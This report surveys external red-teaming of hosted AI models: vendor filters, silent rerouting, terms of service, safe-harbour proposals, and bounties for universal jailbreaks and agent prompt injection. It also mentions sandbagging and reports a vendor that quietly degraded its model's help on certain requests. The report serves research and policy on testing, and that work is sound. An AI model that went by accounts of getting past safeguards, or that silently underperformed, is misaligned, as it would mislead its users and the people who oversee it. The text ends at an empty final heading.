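# External red-teaming of hosted AI models: how vendors limit access and what gets published

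## How outsiders test a hosted AI model

Most of the powerful AI models in use today are hosted models, which run on the servers of the vendor that develops or serves them. Everyone else reaches them through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Customers of OpenAI, the vendor of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the vendor of Claude, send text to the model and get text back, but they never hold a copy of the model.

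In external red-teaming, people outside the vendor try to make a model fail so that they can report the failure. The model might, for example, give usable advice on building a weapon, or attack a computer it had no permission to touch. Much of the work is elicitation, which means drawing out a behaviour or ability that the model has but does not show by default. With a hosted model, all of this happens on the vendor's machines and under the vendor's rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments still rest on public information and publicly accessible products. This section therefore starts with what happens to a single request from a paying customer.

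### The path of a request

Suppose a tester wants to find out whether a model will help a beginner break into a computer network. She opens an account, accepts the vendor's terms (which she can read in full), and sends her first question. Vendors arrange the later stages differently, and some stages can run at the same time.

A rate limiter caps how many requests an organisation may send per minute and how much text they may contain. A request over the cap gets an error code and never reaches the model. Testers can see most of what this stage does. OpenAI's *Rate limits* page for developers lists the figures a response can include, such as the remaining allowance and the time until it resets.

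Requests and answers also pass through a safety filter, or classifier, a separate program that can block or divert them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked customer receives a normal response with a label that marks the stop and usually names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The response does not show which words set the filter off. Harmless questions can trigger it too. The newsletter Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the filter on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer while it runs an extra check, and its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice about this check does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

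Anthropic calls a block by its filter a "refusal". In this report, "refusal" means the model itself declined to answer, and "block" means a filter prevented the answer. A refusal is evidence of how the vendor trained the model, but a block may occur before the model generates any text.

Some flagged requests go to a weaker model instead. On Anthropic's API, this happens only if the customer turns the feature on. The response then names the model that answered, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. For about an hour after a switch, later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model without a marker, though the response still names the correct model. Testers who save only the text of the answers may therefore not know which model wrote them. Test software can also switch models. Inspect, a testing program published by the British government's AI Security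 Institute, can continue a Claude Fable 5 run on the older Claude Opus 4.8 whenever the filter stops a request, in which case the score reflects both models.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to the company's *Cyber Safety*. The request logs included the name of the model that responded, but at first only a trial version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice when a request was rerouted.

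If the filter lets the question through, the model answers or refuses, and the tester reads the result. She can see a summary of the model's reasoning, but Anthropic blocks requests to reproduce the reasoning itself. She also can't be certain that she is getting the model's full ability. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, and that users would see no sign of it. The limit came to light only through this disclosure. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage from the system card, Anthropic's 319-page report on the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic put the affected share at roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). That share is small for customers in general, but a tester who studies whether models can speed up AI research would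 send exactly these requests. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible.

A filter can also stop an answer partway through. If the text arrives piece by piece, the tester sees the beginning of the answer before it stops. If the answer arrives all at once and diversion is on, Anthropic drops the unfinished part, so the answer seems to have been blocked before the first word. The tester can then tell that the model had started to reply only from the count of tokens, the word fragments in which vendors measure text. Careful testers keep these counts, because a partial answer suggests that the model itself did not refuse.

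The vendor then logs the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, answers and data such as classifier outputs for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or protect against harm. Customers can apply for an exemption, but without one the vendor may hold a fuller record of the test than the tester does.

Finally, the vendor may review the account. OpenAI says repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 trigger an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. The tester does not see beforehand how close she is to the threshold. A red-teamer's traffic resembles an attacker's, and OpenAI concedes in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Customers who think this has happened to them can appeal to its support staff.

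### Who is testing, and with what access

A tester's relationship with the vendor determines how much of the hosted system she can see or change. An ordinary customer gets the public product with every filter in place.

Members of a vendor's programme pass some form of vetting and in return get looser safeguards or a more capable model. OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, includes the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approval for Blue covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, and the specialist models need separate approval. When OpenAI piloted the programme, it stated that trusted users must still follow its usage policies.

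A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model under an agreement with the vendor, often before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such testing for GPT-5. Evaluators received early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI agreed to retain no data where the test required it. Several organisations could read the model's reasoning directly, which helped them look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. For some work, OpenAI also supplies a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. In exchange, evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers them payment that never depends on the result.

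| | Ordinary customer | Programme member | Contracted evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Public version | Public version or an approved specialist model | Early versions, sometimes a helpful-only model |
| Safety filters | On | Often looser in the approved field | On, off or both, as agreed |
| Model's reasoning | Summary at most | Usually the same as a customer | Sometimes direct access |
| Main obligations | Vendor's terms and policies | The same, plus conditions of approval | Non-disclosure agreement and vendor review |

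Testers can have different depths of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. White-box access lets them see and change everything, including the weights, which are the numbers set by training. A contract does not by itself give testers deeper access. An evaluator who sends questions to a helpful-only model and reads the answers still has black-box access. In describing what it gave the testers of GPT-5, OpenAI mentions reasoning traces but not weights.

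### Two questions, and the meaning of finding nothing

A test can measure what the underlying model can do or how well the deployed product, including its filters and account reviews, resists deliberate misuse. An ordinary customer can study the product's resistance fairly directly if she records which product she used and when. For example, OpenAI's safeguards differ between its API and its coding tool Codex, and the question about protein got a normal answer soon after it had triggered a downgrade.

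The first question is much harder to answer from the same position, because when the product gives no useful help with a break-in, the model may lack the skill, it may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the answer. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the AI Security Institute therefore asked vendors for a helpful-only model alongside the release version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access. With both versions, an evaluator can measure the ability first and then see how much of it the safeguards keep from users.

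Testers with limited access to a model can miss a dangerous skill. Suppose a tester asks a hosted model to find a password hidden on a practice computer. She is testing for a dangerous skill, so finding the password would count as a failure. The model never finds it in twenty runs. A test like this that finds no failure is called a null result. A second team then tests the same model without filters and with better tools, and it finds the password in six of twenty runs. The model had the skill all along, so the first tester's null result was a false negative.

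The second team's score of six in twenty is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a third team with more time might get twelve. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit abilities close to the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach. It also found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence of poor performance in the others.

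A score meant as a lower bound can also come out too high if evaluators tune their prompts on the same puzzles they later use for scoring, so the institute uses separate puzzles for tuning and scoring.

### Lost before discovery, lost after it

A real failure can escape notice at two points. The first is during testing, before anyone has found it. The tester may run out of requests, a filter may block the questions that would have exposed the failure, another model may answer in place of the one being tested, or the vendor may suspend the account. The tester then has no finding for anyone to suppress, and readers of her report see only that she found nothing.

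Findings can also be lost after a tester discovers a failure. A confidentiality clause may cover the failure, the vendor's review may remove a detail, or a long report may be cut to a paragraph in a system card. Brundage and colleagues note that one can rarely tell from public information whether negative findings were softened or withheld. Better access reduces the number of failures testers miss, but it does not prevent these later losses, which depend on who may publish what.

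The vendor, the public and regulators can end up knowing different things about the same test. The vendor usually knows most, because it can hold the logs and it reviews a contracted evaluator's report before publication. The public sees what the tester and the vendor release. A regulator may see more than the public, depending on its powers and agreements. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive full reports, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. Testers may also withhold information from the vendor. The AI Security Institute wanted to keep its full testing methods from the companies, and it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security.

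### Why vendors limit access

Outside testers accept several of vendors' reasons for these limits. The most serious is the risk of misuse. Attackers can exploit a weakness with the same knowledge that defenders use to find it, and a vendor who sees only text cannot easily tell an attacker from a defender. Understanding AI reports that Claude Fable 5 without its safeguards would have the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided in April 2026 not to release to the general public. Measures against attackers also affect testers. Anthropic charges for blocked requests in three policy areas, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Every blocked request also counts against the customer's rate limit, whoever sent it.

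Vendors also limit access to protect trade secrets. A model's unreleased versions, its reasoning and the methods behind it are valuable to competitors, and Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to develop competing models. Security is another reason, because anyone who obtained a helpful-only model could use it for harmful requests. OpenAI requires strict security measures for this kind of access. The AI Security Institute, which has an interest in wide access, acknowledged that an evaluator's work might produce systems riskier than the ones it started with.

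Another reason to limit access is that each answer takes up computing capacity that other customers want. OpenAI says its rate limits help prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its servers, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* also cites misuse and capacity.

None of these reasons supports every limit. Server load can justify a cap on requests, but not a requirement that the vendor approve a tester's report. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to give outsiders a copy of a model's weights, but it hardly justifies withholding the fact that a safeguard failed. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential. They point out, however, that companies in other industries routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, penetration testers and product laboratories under controlled terms.

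## Testing as an ordinary customer: terms of service, bans and legal risk

Anyone with a payment card can start testing a hosted model within minutes, without asking the vendor. But opening an account means accepting a contract, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts prohibit much of what red-teamers do. If testers go ahead anyway, the vendor can close their accounts and could in principle sue them.

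### What the terms forbid

Each vendor publishes a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its models. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make its usage policies part of the customer's agreement, so a business that breaks them also breaches its contract.

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November 2026 bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" but defines neither phrase. The first could cover only deliberate attempts to draw out harmful answers, or it could extend to a school nurse who checks whether ChatGPT gives teenagers sensible advice about dieting. OpenAI also forbids trying to extract the model's protected reasoning by reverse engineering or getting round safeguards.

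The same document permits "research" and "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission is part of OpenAI's rules against using its models to train competing ones and applies only within those rules. Running a benchmark therefore does not by itself count as copying the model, but a tester who gave her transcripts to a rival vendor as training material would still break the training rules, even if she had collected them for an evaluation. The ban on unsolicited safety testing also still applies. OpenAI grants exceptions to some of its bans case by case, and each one covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

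Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of 26 November 2026, forbids users to bypass guardrails intentionally "without prior authorization from Anthropic", including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. Customers may therefore red-team Claude if Anthropic agrees first, but they may not open extra accounts to avoid detection or a new account after a ban. Anthropic also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This might affect testers who insult a chatbot for hours to see how it reacts, though they could argue that the test was not needless.

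Anthropic's policy has an exception for security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. A bank's security team can use Claude to look for vulnerabilities in the bank's own network, for example, but the exception does not give anyone permission to attack Claude itself.

A tester's request for help with a weapon can break both the rule against bypassing safeguards and the rule against weapons development. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five vendors prohibited platform abuse, which often included breaching guardrails and evading bans. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had specific rules about weapons, and Anthropic's list of prohibitions was the longest.

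Google's terms were less clear. Davidson and colleagues found separate terms for the Gemini API and for Google's APIs in general, plus a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, so a Gemini tester would first have to work out which document applied. They also judged the wording broad and vague. They concluded that studies of how easily guardrails fail would break the vendors' rules, whether or not anyone called the work red-teaming. They want vendors to add a standard "research use" clause that permits genuine research under ethical oversight.

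### How vendors enforce the rules

OpenAI looks for violations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other automated tools, along with human review and user reports, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Anthropic may warn a customer it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account. The warning seems to be a recent addition. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates Anthropic's new policy to 12 November 2026 and reports that the earlier wording began with throttling. Anthropic also says that triggering one of its filters does not in itself mean the user has broken the policy.

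OpenAI's appeals process helps customers the company has misjudged, but it does much less for red-teamers. If a red-teamer really was doing unsolicited safety testing, OpenAI made no mistake under its own rules, however good her reasons were. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't mention a way to appeal and refers readers to a support centre for more about its practices.

### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

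*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to change these rules. Its 23 authors included specialists in AI testing, security and law, and several had themselves been affected by the rules. They examined the published policies of seven developers and recorded, among other things, whether each one protected good-faith researchers from legal action, explained how it enforced its policy, gave users reasons for its decisions, and heard appeals. The table shows the policies as they stood in early 2024.

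| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Explains enforcement | Gives reasons | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Google | None | No | In part | No |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

The partial protections were narrow. Anthropic's and Meta's covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised account access, and both companies kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if testers immediately reported any forbidden outputs and used them only to document the result.

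Longpre and colleagues also knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check how many cases there were or what the researchers had done. The one case they describe involves the image generator Midjourney. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, showed with Gary Marcus that the system reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to start again.

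The paper proposes that companies make two promises. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It treats their access as authorised and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. Someone other than the company must be able to judge what counts as good faith. In a technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and reinstates any it has penalised wrongly. Researchers would need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still close an account. In return, they would report flaws promptly, keep details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

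Longpre and colleagues would make protection depend on a person's conduct, which a court or reviewer would examine afterwards. They acknowledge that attackers could call themselves researchers and that it is difficult to tell the two apart without a notable burden on the developer. But anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules could not claim protection, so an attacker would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher.

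This answer works well for lawsuits, since a court can look at the whole record before it decides, but less well for account suspensions, because an attacker who obtained dangerous instructions already has them by the time anyone reviews his conduct. The authors therefore suggest that researchers register their projects in advance, with their affiliation, topic and account details. The company could suspend unregistered accounts as it does now, and check registered ones against their stated plans. Universities or nonprofits could also vet researchers and take responsibility for misuse of the access they give out. The University of Michigan has already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Since the proposed promise concerns penalties on accounts, a company could keep it with all its safety filters on, so someone posing as a researcher would get more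 attempts but not an unfiltered model.

The paper acknowledges that others may weigh these risks differently and that the trade-off needs more empirical study. A register run by trusted institutions would also favour people who work at such institutions, and the lone artist in the Midjourney case might have had trouble getting on it.

### What vendors have changed since

OpenAI acted first, in January 2024. After seeing a draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors still found the scope ambiguous. OpenAI's usage policies of November 2026 do not mention this safe harbour, and they ban unsolicited safety testing with no exception for academics. A university researcher would do well to ask OpenAI in writing whether the safe harbour or the ban applies to her.

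In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban those who expose flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported in February 2025 that still no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, published a ready-made scheme called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to take no legal action against it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The scheme is close to the legal safe harbour that Longpre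 and colleagues proposed. HackerOne's announcement contains no promise about suspended accounts.

The scheme also binds only those who adopt it, and only for AI systems they own or control. An airline that adopts it for a chatbot built on another company's model can authorise tests of the chatbot, but testers still need the model vendor's permission to test the model itself. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the scheme. Testers should check that the commitment appears on the vendor's own programme page before relying on it.

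### Legal exposure in the United States

Breach of contract would be the simplest claim for a vendor to bring against a tester, because the tester accepted the terms and then broke them. Where the dispute would be heard depends on the vendor. Davidson and colleagues note that disputes go to Texas under xAI's terms and to Hangzhou, China, under DeepSeek's.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against computer misuse, is less predictable. It allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Longpre and colleagues warn that AI developers could use it against researchers who get a model to do something unintended, though they add that the legal analysis of such attacks is complicated. They also note that companies have used the law against security researchers in the past. In early 2024, OpenAI alleged that the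 New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking, as part of an attempt to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed.

Violating the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can also be a crime. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges under the act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy applies to federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue. It also defines good faith in terms of finding and fixing security flaws, which does not easily cover a test that shows a chatbot giving racially biased housing advice. A vendor that offers a safe harbour can promise not to sue, but it cannot promise that the state will not prosecute. Some places ban generating certain content, particularly images and video, even for research or with the vendor's permission.

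The third law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the government considers temporary exemptions. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers get past the safeguards of generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne and two other organisations asked the government to extend it to research on other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote that such research is valuable. Trade groups objected that the request was too broad, and groups that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared it would cover disc players with AI built in.

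In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended against the exemption. She accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that vendors restrict it through their terms of service and account suspensions, not through section 1201, and could continue to do so after an exemption because they control their own platforms. She cited Longpre and colleagues, who say in their safe-harbour paper that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. She also doubted that account requirements, rate limits and safety filters count as access controls protected by section 1201, or that researchers circumvent them in the legal sense.

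The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that denying the exemption for AI security research was not a judgement on the policy behind the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

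Testers lost the petition, but the reasoning is slightly favorable to them. If the Register is right, a tester who words prompts to get past a filter is probably not violating section 1201. But she called the record she relied on thin, and a court could disagree. People who violate the section wilfully and for financial gain can face criminal charges, so a paid tester faces more legal risk than an unpaid one. The current exemptions run until October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17*. The Register invited researchers to petition again in the next round if they can show that section 1201 itself hinders them, and suggested that Congress might wish to act.

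### Has fear of the rules stopped research?

Supporters of a safe harbour say the rules have a chilling effect, with researchers dropping projects or withholding findings for fear of the consequences. The restrictive terms are public and at least one suspension is well described, but there is much less evidence that research went undone as a result.

Longpre and colleagues report several kinds of damage: researchers delay work until someone else has gone first, choose harmless topics over offensive or dangerous ones, and share sensitive findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledge that the sample is skewed because it leaves out people who decided against doing safety research. This could hide the most serious cases. But people campaigning for a rule change may be more likely than others to remember the times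 when the old rule got in their way.

It is also hard to tell from published work how much the fear of being banned affects which models researchers test. In 2024 most of this research dealt with OpenAI's models or with Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. Llama's popularity is consistent with such fear, since a researcher who runs a model on her own computer has no account to lose. OpenAI's popularity fits less well, because its terms prohibited the same tests. The paper attributes it to easy access, strong models and many users, and notes that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Researchers may therefore have chosen these models largely for convenience, rather than out of fear.

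The terms have not stopped the field as a whole. The safe-harbour paper cites dozens of published studies that found weaknesses in released models, and the Copyright Office had several of these studies before it when it considered the petition. If the terms deter people, they probably deter them from particular kinds of test, such as those involving disturbing images or models that use tools. Longpre and colleagues suspect this but do not measure it.

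Later work has not filled the gap. Davidson and colleagues inferred the effects on research from the vendors' terms, and they recommend interviewing affected researchers next. In the copyright proceeding, supporters of the exemption said researchers had declined to do certain work because they feared losing their accounts, but the Register found no evidence that section 1201 was the cause. The evidence is firmer for social media. The safe-harbour paper cites a 2023 news report on more than 100 researchers who said they had stopped studying the platform X, with fear of a lawsuit among the reasons. The paper gives no such count for AI models and describes no case of an AI vendor suing a safety researcher.

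Some of the fear of testing may have little to do with the terms of service. In a talk with almost the same title as the paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentions researchers who worry that an unwelcome test could stop the company from hiring them later, which no safe harbour would prevent. Some failures have probably gone unfound because people were afraid to look, but nobody yet knows how many.

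### The tester's choices

The safest course is to ask the vendor for written permission. Anthropic's policy expressly allows for this, and a tester who has permission does not breach the ban on bypassing guardrails and can answer any claim that her access was unauthorised. But asking takes time and reduces her independence, since the vendor learns what she is looking for and may refuse or never reply. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policies exempted research and received no answer. Some vendors also run programmes for approved researchers, with their own conditions.

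She can also test without trying to get past any safeguard. This works for studying false medical information, bias or needless blocking, which appear in ordinary use. Anthropic invites users to report harmful answers by email or with a button in the product, so reporting is clearly within its rules. OpenAI's rules leave some doubt, because nobody outside the company knows how much "unsolicited safety testing" covers. She can learn from such a test what an average customer is likely to see, but little about what a determined attacker could get.

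Other testers go ahead without permission, and many published studies appear to have been done this way. Such work is valuable because the vendor can't steer or delay it, and because it can address questions a vendor is unlikely to approve. Few companies would have commissioned a study of their own model's plagiarism, for example. These testers should expect to lose the account and should consider what else depends on it. A doctoral student who needs the same API for her thesis has more at stake than a journalist with a monthly subscription. Testers should also get legal advice first, ideally through an institution that will support them if there is a dispute. They should follow the duties that Longpre and colleagues propose for researchers, even though the vendor has promised nothing in return. A complete log and a prompt report to the vendor are the best evidence of good faith they can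 have if they appeal a suspension or go to court.

Finally, she can run a downloadable model on her own machine, where she has no account to suspend and no rate limit, and can examine the model's internals. She is still bound by a licence, and the one for Llama 2 allowed Meta to end a user's rights if she used the model's outputs in an intellectual-property lawsuit. The larger drawback is that she is testing a different product. A weakness in a downloaded model may be worth looking for in a hosted one, but the hosted model has had different training and is protected by filters and account reviews that her copy lacks.

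## Testing by invitation: researcher programmes, bug bounties and vetted access

A tester who doesn't want to risk her account can apply to one of the vendor's own programmes. Some only save her money, such as API-credit schemes, in which the vendor covers part or all of the cost of her requests. OpenAI offers credits to outside assessors as one form of payment. Credits make longer tests affordable, but they don't by themselves loosen a filter or lift a ban in the usage policy.

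Other programmes change what a tester can examine or earn. Bug bounties pay people who report flaws, and public contests do the same for a short period with many more participants. Vetted-access tiers give approved users a less restricted or more capable model. Vendors also keep lists of experts to invite directly. All of these are safer for the tester than testing without permission, but the vendor decides who takes part and which failures count.

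### Bounties for safety failures

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, paid up to $20,000 for software flaws and nothing for harmful answers. According to The Verge Today's *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, the company argued that model safety problems did not fit well into such a programme. OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up separate bounties for one kind of safety failure, the universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to produce an answer its safeguards should prevent, and a universal one works across a wide range of questions. Someone trying to build a weapon would need many answers, so a universal jailbreak would help them far more than one that works for a single question.

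Two current bounties cover biological weapons. OpenAI turned a temporary contest into a permanent private programme in July (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic runs the other, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| | OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Applicants approved on name, affiliation and experience | Approved applicants, through HackerOne |
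| What counts | A universal jailbreak that passes a fixed biology challenge | A new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to a set of biology questions |
| Model | GPT-5.6 only, from 28 July 2026 | Anthropic's latest and most advanced model |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Safety filters | On | On |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement, which also covers jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed |

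Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of the model with the same filters that customers face, so they can try many more prompts than they could afford as customers. Their findings apply to the real product, though they learn less about the underlying model. Anthropic grades each answer for detail and accuracy on an internal scale and decides at its sole discretion what earns a reward.

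In July, OpenAI doubled its top reward to $50,000, but did not disclose in its announcement how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won. It may have raised the reward because the challenge had proved too hard or because it wanted more applicants. OpenAI also promised to tell participants about later changes in scope, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the programme now covers GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

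OpenAI also has a public programme for other dangers, the Safety Bug Bounty, which it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026). It deals mainly with agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing or sending email. One danger is prompt injection, where an agent obeys text that an attacker has planted, for example on a web page. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify, so one that made 1,000 out of 10,000 agents leak their users' data would not. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500, for severe problems that testers can reproduce consistently and that come with suggested fixes.

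The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, so a tester with a universal jailbreak for biology has to apply to the private programme. Anthropic's public bounty for security flaws also excludes jailbreaks, along with harmful content and false statements by the model. Anthropic asks people to report those by email.

### One bounty's rules, worked through

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the contest that preceded the permanent programme, shows how much testing narrow rules can exclude. OpenAI invited experts it already trusted and considered new applicants. It offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat in the desktop version of Codex, without triggering moderation.

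Suppose a tester on the programme finds a real weakness. She would still miss the main prize in any of these cases:

- Her prompt works in ChatGPT or through the API, but not in the desktop version of Codex.
- It gets answers to four of the five questions.
- She gets all five answers but needs a different prompt for each.
- The model gives dangerous biological advice in reply to a question that isn't one of the five.
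- The prompt works only after a long conversation.
- The model answers all five questions, but the exchange triggers moderation, perhaps after she has already read the answers.
- Another participant has already won with a different universal jailbreak.
- The model helps with a chemical weapon, a cyberattack or fraud.
- The model gives a harmful answer to an ordinary user who wasn't trying to trick it.

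In the 2026 contest, OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for "partial wins", but only at its own discretion. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten of its biology and chemistry questions with several prompts. The 2026 contest had no fixed prize for this.

Requiring one prompt to work on every question also makes an unreliable jailbreak look weaker than it is. Suppose a prompt works four times out of five on each question, and success on one question doesn't affect the others. In a single run, it would work on all of five questions about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), and on all of ten about 11% of the time. A judge who ran the prompt once would probably reject it, while an attacker could repeat each question until the model answered.

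These rules help the vendor. Fixed questions let it compare entries, a narrow scope directs testers towards the harm it fears most, and requiring a single prompt screens out lucky results. But if nobody wins, the vendor can conclude only that no approved participant met all the conditions before the deadline, not that the model is safe in biology, let alone in general.

### What participants may say

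The non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 contest covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they take part. They need permission to reveal the questions, the other participants' identities, or anything about the filters or the models. They may not disclose a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it, although Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

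Publishing a working jailbreak could let attackers copy it before the vendor repairs the filter, and publishing a list of forbidden biology questions might help someone who wants to cause harm. These are good reasons for secrecy, but they apply less to a general description of a fixed jailbreak, and hardly at all to a count of the jailbreaks found.

Anthropic's security bounty, which covers flaws in its code and infrastructure, gives testers more freedom to disclose what they find than its model safety programme does. Testers must wait for the company's written confirmation before they disclose a flaw, but Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and will never stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic makes no such promise in its model safety programme. A tester who found that a jailbreak of Anthropic's model also worked on a rival's would apparently need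 Anthropic's consent to warn the rival.

### Who decides that a failure is real

The vendor usually judges whether a reported failure counts, and it may disagree with the person who found it. After the launch of Claude Fable 5, a researcher claimed to have got past the model's safeguards. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined his examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. Anthropic said the rest contained only general information that was already public. Testers can honestly mistake another model's output for Fable 5's, because a flagged request may go to a different model. Anthropic is well placed to check because it can keep the logs, but it also has an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't repeat the check.

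People with no stake in Fable 5 disagreed about another of its failures. Soon after launch, researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that this discovery led to the American government's action against Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, examined the jailbreak and found it easy to carry out, but argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and saw no danger that other public models didn't already pose, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026).

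The disagreement was about how much the jailbreak mattered, since nobody seriously disputed that it worked. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. It has proposed a framework and opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. A shared scale would make it easier to challenge a vendor's verdict, but Anthropic still reviews the submissions under this programme.

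### What the contests found

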